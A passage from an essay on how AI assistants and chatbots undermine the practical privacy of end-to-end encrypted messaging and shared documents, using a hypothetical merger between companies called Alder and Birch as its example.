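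The other view is that encryption mostly changes where data is read. Meredith Whittaker of Signal comes close to this view when she warns that AI agents will access encrypted apps and send what they find to a server. Edgeless Systems makes a related point about cloud storage, where data is still readable in the provider's memory even when customers use their own keys. On this view, a service can truthfully advertise end-to-end encryption while more and more of the conversation passes through an AI assistant running alongside it.

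Both views are consistent with the merger. Encryption hid the price from four hubs, but one request to a chatbot revealed it to another company. The disagreement is mainly about how much sensitive text people will give to AI services, and whether those services will process it where their operators can't read it.

Having a chatbot read texts, rather than an AI inside a carrier, can still be a substantial protection. A carrier is hard to avoid, and an AI inside one could read the texts of people who never chose to use AI. A chatbot receives only what someone gives it, so a careful user can keep a document away from it. That precaution is less useful when several people share the document. Alder can forbid its own lawyers to use outside assistants, but it can't tell whether someone at Birch has asked one to explain the draft.
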